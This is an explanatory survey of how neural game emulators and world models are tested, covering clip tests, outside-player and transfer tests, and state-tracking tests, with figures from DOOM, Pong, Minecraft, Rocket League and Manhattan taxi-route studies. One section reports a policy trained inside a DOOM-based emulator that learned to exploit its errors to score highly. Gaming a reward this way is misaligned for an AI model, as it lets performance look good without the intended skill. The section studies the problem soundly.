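Besides scoring recordings, researchers have used three tests. In a clip test, people watch short videos and say which came from the real game. In an outside-player test, a person or a policy that had no part in training the emulator plays inside it. In a transfer test, a new policy learns entirely inside the emulator and then plays the real game. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recommends the transfer test for emulators meant to train agents, and long sessions of controlled play for those meant for people.

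### Clips of DOOM

GameNGen, the DOOM emulator that Valevski and colleagues built in 2024, is an early example of a clip test. They wanted people to play in the emulator but could not collect enough human play to train it, so they trained an agent to play DOOM and recorded it from its first random moves to its most skilled games. The agent gained points for hitting enemies, picking up items and entering new areas, and lost points for taking damage. The rewards were meant to produce varied, humanlike play rather than a high game score.

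Valevski and colleagues trained the emulator on about 70 million frames of this play. They adapted it from Stable Diffusion, which normally generates images from text, by replacing the text with key presses and adding past frames as an extra input.

At first the network trained only on true past frames, so its rollouts deteriorated after 20 to 30 steps, even when the player stood still. Valevski and colleagues fixed the problem by adding a random amount of noise to the past frames in training and giving the network the noise level as an input. The network had to produce a clean frame from noisy ones, so it learned to correct small errors instead of carrying them into later frames.

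The picture then stayed sharp for many minutes, but given the same actions, the emulator and the original game often diverged after a few steps because small differences in movement speed added up. Frame-by-frame scores fell even when the predicted game looked right, so Valevski and colleagues also asked people to judge it.

Ten raters watched clips of the emulator and the real game side by side and picked the one they thought was real. They were right 58 per cent of the time for clips of 1.6 seconds and 60 per cent for clips of 3.2 seconds. In another 150 comparisons, which used 3-second clips from 5 to 10 minutes into a session, the raters were right 50 per cent of the time, the same as guessing.

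### What the raters' score rules out

The standard error of a proportion near one half, measured from 150 comparisons, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{150}} \approx 0.041$$

A 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 42 to 58 per cent. These raters are therefore unlikely to be able to pick the real game much more than 58 per cent of the time in clips of this kind, though they could still have a slight ability to tell it from the emulator. The 58 per cent from the shortest clips is at the edge of the range. The calculation treats the 150 answers as independent, so if a few raters gave many answers each, the true interval is probably wider.

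The earlier figures are harder to interpret because the paper reports ten raters and 130 clips but not the number of answers. If every rater judged every clip, there were about 650 answers for each length, and both scores are clearly above chance. If the raters divided the clips, there were about 65 answers for each length, and neither score is clearly different from chance.

Three-second clips are also too short to reveal many faults. If an emulator moved the player to a different part of the level once a minute, only about one clip in 20 would show the move, so the emulator would do nearly as well in this test as one without the fault. The 50 per cent result is good evidence that the picture doesn't decay over a long session, but not that events in the first minute still affect the tenth.

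Valevski and colleagues, who knew GameNGen's weaknesses, could often identify the real game after a few seconds of play. The raters' score therefore depends on their knowledge as well as on the emulator. Andrecki and Taylor claim that an emulator and a game are hard to tell apart. For GameNGen, this is true of newcomers watching short clips but often not of experts.

One small part of the screen can be enough for people to tell an emulator from the real environment. *NeuralOS* (2025) describes an emulator of a Linux desktop and a similar test with clips of 10 to 60 seconds. The researchers ran the test with and without the bottom 40 pixels of the screen, a tenth of its height, because that strip contained clues such as a flickering display of free disk space. With the strip removed, people's accuracy fell close to chance, so the emulator matched the desktop through a poorer channel than the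 full screen.

An AI model can replace human raters, but it may be more lenient. In *WMEval* (2026), three people rated 126 videos from five systems for how well the scene matched its description, without knowing which system had made each one. Videos from Unity, an ordinary game engine, averaged 0.904, and those from the emulator Project Genie averaged 0.780. An AI judge gave the same two systems 0.917 and 0.890. It ranked the five systems in almost the same order as the people did, but it put Unity only 0.027 ahead of Project Genie, compared with 0.124 in the human ratings.

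### Playing DOOM differently from the agent

GameNGen's memory covers only about three seconds of play, but much of the game's state, such as the player's health, ammunition and weapons, persists for longer because it is shown on the screen. The network fills in the rest from patterns in the agent's play. For example, the remaining ammunition is a clue to whether the player has already cleared an area of enemies.

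These patterns fail when a person plays in an unusual way. The agent usually fired when enemies were present, so gunfire and enemies appeared together in the recordings. If a player holds down the fire key in an empty room, GameNGen may produce an enemy.

The emulator also makes mistakes in places the agent never explored. To see how much the training data mattered, Valevski and colleagues trained a second emulator on random key presses and tested both emulators on recordings of human play. The table shows the PSNR after three seconds of rollout, where higher is better.

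| Distance from the start of the level | Trained on the agent's play | Trained on random play |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 20.9 dB | 20.2 dB |
| Middle | 20.2 dB | 16.5 dB |
| Far | 17.5 dB | 15.4 dB |

Both kinds of recording cover the area near the start, so the two emulators did about equally well there. The agent helped most at middle distances, which random play rarely reached. Both emulators did worst in the far areas.

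An emulator can also learn to draw a game before it learns the rules. A version trained on 1 million frames drew new viewpoints well, but players could not kill the monsters. A player would discover this at the first encounter with a monster, but someone watching clips would notice only if a clip showed a fight.

Playing can also reveal abilities that recordings would miss. Valevski and colleagues pasted a monster from a later level into a frame from an early one and started the emulator from the edited frame. In many cases the monster moved, shot at the player and caused damage, although the training data contained no such scene. They describe these results as preliminary.

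### An outside player in Pong

Lu and colleagues applied both the outside-player test and the transfer test to Atari Pong. They reproduced five agents that learn using a world model: DreamerV3, DIAMOND, TWISTER, Simulus and STORM. Like SimPLe, all five alternate between playing the real game and practising inside the model. After training, Lu and colleagues froze each world model so that it could no longer learn.

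They then connected the emulator to a controller that had learned on real Pong and was unrelated to the five agents. The controller chose each action from the latest generated frame, for up to 512 steps. Oh and colleagues had run a similar test with DQN in 2015, but they regularly restarted their network from true frames.

All five models made obvious mistakes. The ball vanished in DreamerV3's model, and the player's paddle vanished in DIAMOND's. In TWISTER's, the ball and paddle interacted in ways Pong does not allow. The ball reversed direction for no reason in Simulus's model, and in STORM's the paddle did not respond to the controls. Lu and colleagues chose these as examples and note that the same fault could occur in several models.

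The rollouts had looked consistent when the agents' own policies were in control. Each policy had developed together with its world model, so the model had learned mainly from the situations that policy produced. A test using only the agent's own policy would have missed the faults.

Lu and colleagues inspected the rollouts by eye and did not count the faults. Their examples show that all five models visibly differ from Pong, but not how long a person typically has to watch before noticing.

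### Learning Pong inside a frozen emulator

For the transfer test, Lu and colleagues trained a policy from scratch inside each frozen model, using the agent's original learning method. Each policy then played 20 games of real Pong. A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, and the first to 21 wins, so scores range from −21 to 21. The ranges in the table are standard deviations across the 20 games.

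| Agent | Published score | Reproduced agent | New policy from the frozen model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −4.0 | −5.5 ± 3.3 | −20.9 ± 0.3 | −15.5 |
| DIAMOND | 20.4 | 19.7 ± 2.4 | −9.6 ± 12.6 | −29.3 |
| TWISTER | 20.0 | 17.7 ± 1.3 | −13.3 ± 7.8 | −31.0 |
| Simulus | 19.9 | 20.8 ± 0.6 | −11.6 ± 8.3 | −32.4 |
| STORM | 11.0 | 18.7 ± 1.6 | −21.0 ± 0.0 | −39.7 |

Random play scores about −20.7, so the policies from DreamerV3's and STORM's models had learned nothing useful. The other three policies had learned something but still lost on average, whereas the agents that produced the same models won nearly every point.

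Each reproduced agent and each new policy comes from a single training run, or seed, so the ranges don't show how much the scores would vary between runs. In a later experiment with three seeds, one model's scores had a standard deviation of more than 10 points across seeds. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but all five changes go in the same direction and four are about 30 points or more, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall result.

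The problem also occurs in games other than Pong. Lu and colleagues repeated the test on Atari100K, a benchmark of 26 games in which an agent may take only 100,000 steps in each real game. They left out DIAMOND because it would have taken about 17 days per game on one graphics card.

| Agent | Games in which the new policy did worse | Equal | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 23 | 2 | 1 |
| TWISTER | 22 | 1 | 3 |
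| Simulus | 22 | 1 | 3 |
| STORM | 26 | 0 | 0 |

The counts don't show how large each loss was, and a frozen model can be nearly good enough to train an agent for one game but useless for another. With Simulus's model, the new policy scored 138 in Breakout, compared with 162 for the original agent, and 0 in Kangaroo, compared with 8,220. With TWISTER's model, the new policy scored only about 5 per cent lower than the original agent in Bank Heist but 98 per cent lower in Up N Down.

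STORM's model gave a score of exactly 0 in 13 of the 26 games, including Crazy Climber, where random play earns more than 10,000. If the paddle's failure to respond in Pong is typical of this model, the scores may be 0 because a policy can't learn which actions are good when they all seem to have the same effect.

### Explaining a low transfer score

A low transfer score can come from errors in the emulator or from the learning method. Lu and colleagues also trained policies inside the same five frozen models with a single standard method that received only the generated images. Compared with each model's own learning method, the standard method lowered the score from −9.6 to −19.7 for DIAMOND and raised it from −13.3 to −8.4 for TWISTER. Each comparison used the same emulator, so the differences must come from the learning method or chance. A useful control would be to train a policy in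 real Pong with the same method for the same number of steps. If that policy also failed, the emulator would not be the cause of the low score.

The learning method also matters because, in the original set-ups, only DIAMOND's policy receives generated images. The others receive their models' latent representations, so their scores don't directly test what appears on the screen. The standard method with images comes closer to testing equivalence through a sensory channel, but its results also depend on how well the emulator predicts rewards. A model with perfect images could still train a bad policy if it awarded points at the wrong times.

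In Freeway, the player gets no reward until the chicken has crossed the whole road, which takes a long series of upward moves. The DreamerV3 and TWISTER agents scored 0, and so did the new policies trained in their frozen models. Lu and colleagues explain that these policies never reached the first reward. A tie at 0 provides no evidence about the emulator, since a perfect copy of Freeway could have given the same result. But a policy can learn the game in a frozen model, since the Simulus agent scored 31.6 and the new policy trained in its frozen model scored 30.8.

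### Policies that exploit the emulator's errors

A policy may also fail because it has learned to exploit the emulator's mistakes. In *World Models*, which shares its title with the 2026 survey, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) described this happening in a game based on DOOM. The player must dodge fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. The researchers trained an emulator on 10,000 recordings of random play, then trained a small policy entirely inside it.

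In early experiments, the policy found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting during some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, certain movements made it disappear. Neither trick works in the real game. The policy also received the emulator's internal memory as input, which made such tricks easier to find than from the screen alone.

Training encourages this behaviour because it selects whatever scores best in the emulator. Suppose 1,000 policies would all score 10 in the real game, and the emulator misjudges each one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The emulator is correct on average, but the highest-scoring policy in the emulator will score about 13 there. Training tries far more than 1,000 variations, and it can lead the policy into situations missing from the recordings, where the errors are likely to be much larger.

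Ha and Schmidhuber made exploitation harder by adding randomness to their emulator. It assigns probabilities to what could happen next, and a setting called temperature controls how it samples from them. At a low temperature it almost always picks the most likely outcome, and raising the temperature makes unlikely outcomes more common. They trained a policy at each of five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games.

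| Temperature | Score inside the emulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The policy that scored highest inside the emulator scored lowest in the original environment, slightly below the 210 that random play achieves. It was trained at a temperature where the monsters never fired, whatever the policy did, so it could score well without learning to dodge.

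The best score, 1,092, came at a temperature of 1.15. At 1.00, which leaves the emulator's estimated probabilities unchanged, the score was 868. The difference is about three times its standard error, counting only the variation between games. Making the emulator more random than its estimate therefore seems to have produced a better player, so a higher transfer score doesn't always mean a more faithful emulator.

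A large gap between the two scores is a sign of exploitation, which is a good reason to report both. Lu and colleagues report only the scores in the real game, so it is unclear whether their new policies had found ways to win easily inside the frozen models or had played badly there too.

### How a weak model can train a strong agent

The five agents that Lu and colleagues studied had learned Pong partly by practising inside the same models that later failed. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can be useful during training without being reliable on its own. It only has to be roughly right about situations close to the policy's current play, and each new batch of real recordings updates it. If the policy starts to exploit an error in the model, its next real games will expose it, and the model can learn from those games.

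They tested this explanation by freezing each model after 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the usual training, while the policy continued to learn and to play the real game. All runs continued to 150 per cent. The table gives the final Pong scores.

| Agent | Frozen at 50% | Frozen at 75% | Frozen at 100% | Never frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | 1.0 |
| DIAMOND | 16.2 | 14.5 | 11.4 | 20.8 |
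| TWISTER | 19.2 | 7.4 | 8.8 | 21.0 |
| Simulus | 20.5 | 18.2 | 18.9 | 14.8 |
| STORM | −7.2 | 11.6 | 20.0 | 20.4 |

The explanation fits DreamerV3 best. Its agent had reached −5.5 by the end of normal training, but further practice inside the frozen model brought it down to −21.0. DIAMOND and TWISTER also did worse with frozen models, but Simulus did better, and STORM lost almost nothing when its model was frozen at the end of normal training. Freezing DIAMOND's model earlier did less harm, though it should have done more if updates were the whole explanation. Lu and colleagues conclude that continual updates explain part of the gap.

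Simulus is the most puzzling case. Its frozen model could support a policy that already played well, but a new policy trained inside it scored only −11.6. Perhaps a new policy gets into many situations that an experienced one avoids, and the model handles them badly.

### Making the model learn the ball

Because many of the faults involved the ball, Lu and colleagues tried to make the models learn it better. They used an image-segmentation program to mark the ball in each training frame and added the ball-region error described earlier as a penalty. They trained every model with and without the penalty on the same 100,000 steps of recorded Pong, using three seeds. A standard learner then trained on the generated images.

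| Model | Real Pong score without the ball penalty | With the ball penalty |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.2 ± 3.2 | −13.4 ± 1.7 |
| DIAMOND | −9.6 ± 4.5 | −1.0 ± 4.2 |
| TWISTER | −20.3 ± 0.9 | −8.3 ± 10.5 |
| Simulus | −16.8 ± 3.8 | −5.1 ± 5.7 |
| STORM | −21.0 ± 0.0 | −21.0 ± 0.0 |

Four of the five models improved by 6 to 12 points, though every policy still lost on average. STORM's main fault was that it responded poorly to actions, which a better picture of the ball doesn't fix. Simulus's score improved although its rollouts looked no better under the outside controller, so the two tests can give different results for the same change.

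These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Lu and colleagues tried three penalty strengths for each model, chose the one that scored highest in real Pong, and reported that same score. DIAMOND's score rose from −9.6 to −1.0 with the weakest penalty but fell to −18.7 and −20.8 with the stronger ones.

The choice of training recordings can matter even more than the penalty. When Lu and colleagues trained Simulus's model on games played by the STORM agent instead of the DIAMOND agent, its score without any penalty rose from −16.8 to 1.0. The method also requires someone to know in advance which object matters. That is easy in Pong, but many game rules don't correspond to a particular region of the screen.

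### Minecraft

Larger emulators of more complicated games have done better in some of these tests. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play in Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things in a large open world.

In the outside-player test, a person tried 16 tasks inside the emulator, such as building a wall, riding a boat or using a furnace, and completed 14. The figure was 5 in the larger version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft emulator, and 0 in another, Lucid. Oasis often failed by generating large structures after the player had placed only a few blocks. In the recordings, a few blocks in a row are often the start of a building, so this may be the same kind of mistake GameNGen made with enemies.

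Completing a task shows that the emulator followed the rules well enough for that purpose, but not that each frame matched the real game. The developers chose the tasks themselves. They acknowledge that items in the player's inventory sometimes changed or became unclear, and that the emulator stays consistent only over about the last 9.6 seconds.

Dreamer 4 also tests whether skills practised in the emulator transfer to the real game. Hafner and colleagues first trained a policy to imitate the recorded players, then improved it by practice inside the emulator, without further contact with the real game. They tested it in 1,000 hour-long real games. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of them and an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, and it obtained a diamond in 0.7 per cent. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes on average to find a diamond.

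Practice inside the emulator made the policy more successful and faster than imitation alone did, so the emulator must have been accurate enough for what the policy learned there to work in Minecraft. But this was an easier test than the one Lu and colleagues used. The policy did not start from scratch, every practice session began from a recorded situation, and the training penalised behaviour that moved too far from that of the imitated players. These restrictions gave the policy less room to exploit the emulator's errors, and the emulator never had to predict the results of a complete beginner's actions.

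### Rocket League

*Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* introduced MIRA in July 2026. MIRA imitates Rocket League, a video game in which rocket-powered cars play football. Researchers at General Intuition, Kyutai and Epic Games trained it on 10,000 hours of two-against-two matches between copies of a single bot. MIRA generates the views of all four players at 20 frames per second. Its training clips lasted 4 seconds, but the picture quality held steady over five minutes, the longest period the researchers measured.

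They also tested control with the method described earlier, inferring the players' key presses from the generated video. In a smaller, one-player version, these inferences were 91 per cent as accurate as inferences from real video put through the same image compression. This figure was lowest for actions that were rare in the recordings. It kept rising during training long after the picture had stopped improving, so, as with the small version of GameNGen, the picture became convincing before the control became correct.

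People play Rocket League more slowly and less regularly than the bot, but MIRA generally remained stable when they took over. It could even show all the cars standing still, which never occurred in the training data. But when nobody touched the ball for a while, it tended to speed up and roll towards a goal, probably because the ball is almost always moving in the bot's matches.

The match clock and scoreboard also had faults. In one five-second stretch, the clock read 4:54, 4:53, 4:53, 4:54 and 4:53. The replay after a goal showed a different goal. *StatePlay* (2026) proposes a test that would catch some of these errors by checking whether the timer, health and skill meters in a generated clip match the game's true state.

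Errors in MIRA's controls are the clearest example of a fault that players can notice but viewers can miss. In about 40 minutes of human play, the researchers counted roughly 80 boosts and 30 jumps that the player had not asked for, or one every 22 seconds on average. If these errors came at a steady rate, a player would have about a 94 per cent chance of experiencing at least one within a minute. Someone watching without knowing which keys the player had pressed would see only a car boosting or jumping, which is common in Rocket League.

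Many of the unwanted boosts probably occur because the bot starts almost every match by boosting towards the ball. At kick-off, MIRA tends to show the player's car doing the same even if the player holds back.

The researchers also asked people to compare videos from different versions of MIRA, using real footage as a reference, but did not ask them to tell the emulator from the game. They present MIRA as a step towards emulators accurate enough to train agents, but they don't report testing a policy trained inside it in real Rocket League.

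## Testing whether the emulator keeps track of hidden state

Much of a game's state can matter later without affecting the current screen. In a shell game, for example, the ball's position doesn't affect the picture until somebody lifts a cup. An emulator that has lost track of the ball can still draw a long run of correct frames, and a test that ends before somebody lifts a cup will miss the fault.

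Vafa and colleagues designed direct tests for such faults. They used models that predict sequences of symbols, such as moves in a board game or turns on a taxi route, because experimenters can determine exactly which state each history leads to.

### Right about the next move, wrong about the board

The first example is cumulative Connect-4, in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. Getting four in a row doesn't end the game. The state is the number of disks in each column, and a move is legal if the column has room.

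A model that ignores the history and always gives each column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board. But if the board has 1,000 rows, each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 disks, and no column is full in $(1000/1001)^7$, or 99.3 per cent, of the possible states. Every move the model proposes in those states is legal, so it would get a nearly perfect score on a test of single moves.

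This seems to conflict with a theorem in the same paper. Vafa and colleagues prove that if a model is exactly right about which moves can come next after every possible history, it has recovered the rules completely. Such a model allows a sequence of moves if and only if the game does, because a sequence is legal when each of its moves is legal at the point where it occurs.

However, the theorem covers every history, while the 99.3 per cent is an average over states. All the model's errors occur in the few states with a full column, but every complete game reaches such states. The board has 7,000 spaces, so the first column fills by move 6,994 at the latest, and from then on the model keeps proposing moves in it. The number of disks in a column limits the next move only when the column is full, so the model can score highly without keeping count of the disks.

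### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues therefore compare what a model allows after one history with what it allows after another. Both their tests use the Myhill–Nerode idea that two histories lead to the same state exactly when they have the same possible futures. A board with two columns and two rows can illustrate the tests. L stands for a disk in the left column and R for a disk in the right.

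The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state. For example, LR (left column, then right) and RL both leave one disk in each column, so the same continuations are legal after both. The experimenter samples continuations that the model allows after LR and checks whether it also allows them after RL. The pair fails if the model rejects any of them after RL. The score, called compression precision, is the average share of pairs that pass.

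The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states. Here, LR leaves one disk in each column, while LL fills the left column. The experimenter lists the shortest continuations that are legal after LR but not after LL. These are L and RL, because both put another disk in the left column. Suppose a model gives the answers in the last two columns of this table and otherwise treats the two histories alike.

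| Continuation | Legal after LR | Legal after LL | Model allows it after LR | Model allows it after LL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | yes | no | yes | no |
| RL | yes | no | yes | yes |
| RR | no | yes | yes | no |

Distinction recall is the share of the true differences that the model reproduces. This model correctly rejects L after LL, but it allows a disk in the full left column once another disk has gone into the right one. It therefore reproduces one of the two true differences, and its recall is 50 per cent. Distinction precision is the share of the model's own differences that are real. The model allows L and RR after LR but not after LL. Only L differs in that way in the real environment, so precision is also 50 per cent.

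A model that allows every column at all times gets a perfect score on the compression test because it treats all histories alike, but its distinction recall is 0. A model that treated every list of past moves as a separate situation would tell different states apart but fail the compression test.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They had trained the transformers on routes through Manhattan, each given as a starting intersection, a destination and a series of compass directions. The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. The state is the current intersection and the destination.

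They made three sets of routes and trained a model on each. The first set contains the shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. For the second, they lengthened streets at random to imitate traffic before finding the shortest routes. The third consists of random walks, which take a random legal turn at every intersection.

Between 96 and 99 per cent of the three models' routes for new journeys were valid, and 97 per cent of the shortest-route model's routes were the shortest possible. A probe, a small model that reads a quantity from a network's internal numbers, found the current intersection in over 90 per cent of cases. The models scored much lower on the new tests, which use a scale from 0 to 1.

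| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the location | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model distinguished different states almost perfectly, but when two routes led to the same state, it allowed the same continuations only half the time. Testing only single-turn continuations would not have exposed this, because the model's compression precision on those was 100 per cent.

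Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that each model's routes implied, adding a false street only when a route made no sense without one. The random-walk model's map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. For comparison, the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the model's error rate. The map from those routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors do not explain the model's map.

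### Detours and training data

A model that follows its own route may rarely reach an unfamiliar situation. Vafa and colleagues created such situations by replacing a share of the model's turns with random legal ones, much as a closed road might force a detour, and letting the model continue from there. The table shows the percentage of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
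|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest with traffic | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest routes average about 39 turns, so at the 1 per cent rate roughly a third of them would contain at least one detour. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, so most of the routes with a detour must have failed.

Random walks prepare a model for detours because they include turns that sensible routes leave out. The comparison with the shortest-route model isn't entirely fair, since the random-walk model was 17 times as large and trained on about 39 times as much data. But the traffic model, which was as large as the random-walk model and had about a third as much data, performed worst on detours. The variety of the routes therefore probably explains much of the difference.

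Two models of the board game Othello differed in the same way. One had learned from tournament games and the other from artificially generated ones, and both did well on tests of single moves. The tournament model scored 0.00 on compression precision and 0.27 on distinction recall, while the other scored 0.98 and 1.00. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10 per cent of the moves with other legal ones, the tournament model finished 5 per cent of games without an illegal move, compared with 97 per cent for the other model. Learning to predict moves can therefore be enough to recover a game's states almost completely.

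The tests need only a model's outputs, so the researchers could also apply them to chatbots solving seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same seating plans, it judged further clues consistently in only 21 per cent of cases.

### Thresholds, and a version for frames

A network of this kind gives every move at least a tiny probability, so the experimenter has to choose a threshold above which a move counts as allowed. Vafa and colleagues used 1 per cent. With a threshold of 10 per cent, the random-walk model's compression precision was only 0.16. With a threshold of one in a million, its precision was 0.99, but so many illegal moves then counted as allowed that its distinction recall fell to 0.11.

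They conclude that none of the models is coherent at any threshold. The random-walk model's scores, though, vary a great deal with the threshold. At a threshold of one in ten thousand, its compression precision was 0.79 and both distinction scores were at least 0.97, considerably better than its scores in the main table. The other two models scored below 0.5 on both distinction measures at every threshold.

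The tests also assume that the world is a deterministic finite automaton, which has a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. An Atari game without sticky actions fits this description. Vafa and colleagues expect the ideas to apply to more complicated worlds, but leave that to later work.

A player can press any button at any time, so an experimenter testing a game emulator would have to compare frames rather than legal actions. To test compression, they could look for two action sequences that leave the Atari's 128 bytes of memory identical, then give the emulator the same further actions after each and compare the two videos. To test distinction, they could find two moments with the same screen but different memory, and a series of actions that makes the game's screens differ when played from both. The emulator's screens should then differ in the same way. A tolerance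 for small differences between frames would replace the probability threshold, with a similar trade-off.

Such a test can catch machine C, the bouncing-ball game that freezes after 600 steps. If the ball starts at phase 0, waiting once and waiting 595 times both leave the original's ball in cell 1, moving right. C also displays cell 1 in both cases. After six more waits, the original would still display cell 1 in both cases, but C displays cell 1 in the first and cell 0 in the second. The test exposes C only because one of the histories is nearly 600 steps long.

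A related method uses the network's internal activations. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) measures how much the sets of neurons activated after two histories overlap. The overlap should be large if the histories lead to the same state and small if they don't.

### Leaving a place and coming back

If a player in a three-dimensional world leaves a room and returns to the same spot, the view should be the same as before, provided nothing has changed. *MIND* (2026) measures the squared error between the frame from the earlier visit and the emulator's frame on the return. This is close to a compression test, since staying put and making a round trip are two histories that end in the same state.

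*Addressable Memory for Video World Models* (2026) uses routes that return to their starting point, such as A–B–A and A–B–C–A, and compares the emulator's frames on the return visit with its own frames from the first. This test doesn't need the original environment, but it measures only whether the emulator is consistent with itself. *DreamX-World 1.0* (2026) includes routes that return to a place facing a different direction, and scores them with several measures, some of which tolerate small shifts in position.

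The maze network of Chiappa and colleagues passed an informal version of this test in 2017, when a person turned in a full circle and the same walls reappeared. GameNGen's three seconds of memory would be too short for a longer walk unless something on the screen revealed the hidden state.

An emulator can also pass by replaying a stored picture, without representing the room's layout. *SceneMemBench* (Si, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests the two abilities separately. Some of its tests return the camera to an earlier view, while others show the same scene from a new position, for example after the camera moves forward and then looks back. The benchmark uses 600 camera paths recorded in 33 scenes built in a game engine.

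In one version of the test, every emulator receives the same true video until shortly before the return. In a full turn, for example, it receives the first 270 degrees and generates the last 90. This prevents earlier mistakes, such as turning too far, from counting as failures of memory. Si and colleagues tested six emulators and scored both kinds of return in the same way. On average, the emulators did worse with new views on all six measures.

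In the other version, the emulator generates the whole trip, and an AI judge compares the first and last views on a scale from 0 to 1. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 did best of eight systems. It scored 0.95 for showing the same scene from a familiar view and 0.77 from a new one, but its scores for getting the layout right were lower, at 0.82 for familiar views and 0.52 for new ones. Matrix-Game 3.5 had the best layout scores for new views when it started from true video, but it scored only 0.13 for layout when it had to generate the whole trip. A system with a fairly good memory can therefore score poorly on this version because of errors it makes while generating the trip.

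### Changes that happen out of sight

Repeating an old picture is wrong if something should have changed in the meantime. Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026) tested this in *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* with 225 tasks involving processes such as a match burning or water pouring into a glass. The model has to start the process, hide it by covering the view, switching off the light or turning the camera away, and then show it again. An AI judge decides whether the process continued while it was hidden.

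The process continued in 84.6 per cent of videos from the video generators Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro when it stayed in view, but in only 17.4 per cent when something hid it. The models could usually depict the change, so the interruption caused most of the failures. With Genie 3, which lets the user control the camera, the process continued in 2.9 per cent of videos, and none of these met the requirements for physical plausibility and consistency.

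Ma and colleagues also examined VMem, a model with a dedicated memory for past views. It could reproduce the first picture almost exactly, but the process shown in it did not advance. Such a model could do very well on an A–B–A route and still be wrong about every event that continued out of the player's view.

### A cat that should be on the bed

The largest of these studies, *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, June 2026), tested 23 video models on 9,600 videos. In one scene, a cat on a bedroom floor is about to jump onto the bed. The camera turns away and then back, and by then the cat should be on the bed. When a model fails, the cat may still be on the floor, have vanished or have split into two cats.

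In other videos the camera never turns away, so they provide no evidence about hidden state. An AI judge therefore first checks whether the object left the view and came back in recognisable form. Only 2,073 videos, or 22 per cent, passed this check. A second AI judge then answers yes-or-no questions about the object's position and condition. The table shows six of the 23 models. Image integrity measures how free a video is from faults such as sudden cuts. The two state scores are the judge's average confidence that the object's condition is correct.

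| Model | Image integrity | State while visible | Videos with a usable return | State on return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen3C | 0.749 | 0.558 | 73.0% | 0.640 |
| InSpatio World 14B | 0.824 | 0.668 | 62.3% | 0.664 |
| HyDRA | 0.691 | 0.500 | 33.2% | 0.445 |
| Hunyuan WorldPlay | 0.870 | 0.523 | 20.8% | 0.603 |
| HappyHorse 1.0 | 0.860 | 0.715 | 10.3% | 0.695 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 0.829 | 0.759 | 6.3% | 0.642 |

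Hailuo scored highest for state while the object was visible, but it usually kept the object on screen, so most of its videos didn't test hidden state. Gen3C produced far more usable videos in which the object left the screen and returned, but its state score after the return was almost the same as Hailuo's.

Lu, Zhu and colleagues conclude that image quality does not reliably predict whether a returning object is correct. Their published scores support a slightly weaker claim, that sharp, stable pictures are some evidence of correct hidden state, but not much. Across the 23 models, the correlation between image integrity and state on return is about 0.35, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Leaving out one model with only about three usable returns raises it to about 0.53. The scores for visible objects correlate more strongly with the scores on return, at 0.60 to 0.79.

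The average state score on return also depended on the type of event. Events that moved the object to a new place raised the score by 0.038, while events that changed it in place, such as folding or tipping over, lowered it by 0.068. Gen3C scored 0.711 for objects that moved and 0.559 for objects that changed in place. It stores a three-dimensional record of the scene, which helps it redraw what was there but doesn't include changes it never received.

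Larger models were no better at keeping track of hidden state. The 14-billion-parameter version of the video model Wan 2.1 had more usable returns than the 1.3-billion-parameter version (18.2 per cent against 13.8 per cent), but a lower state score (0.621 against 0.657).

People checked the AI judge by comparing 136 pairs of videos, and they clearly disagreed with it on only 8 pairs about which video showed the object returning in the better state. *World Observer* (2026) objects that such judges rate whether a reappearance looks natural and can't verify where the object moved. This is a serious problem in scenes with several moving objects, but it matters less for the cat because the instructions already determine where it should end up.

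### Cups, tunnels and dominoes

An experimenter can avoid this difficulty by using scenes whose correct outcome is known in advance. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) created 150 animated tasks: 90 about hidden objects and 60 about solid objects that shouldn't pass through one another. A model receives the first half of an animation and generates the second.

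In one task, a turntable holds three identical cups, with a ball under the one at the front. The table turns halfway round, and the model has to show the cup now at the back being lifted. Seedance 2.5 showed the table turning correctly, and its video had no visible error until the cup at the front was lifted instead, with the ball under it. In another task, three balls rolled into a tunnel, and Gemini Omni Flash generated a fourth ball on the other side.

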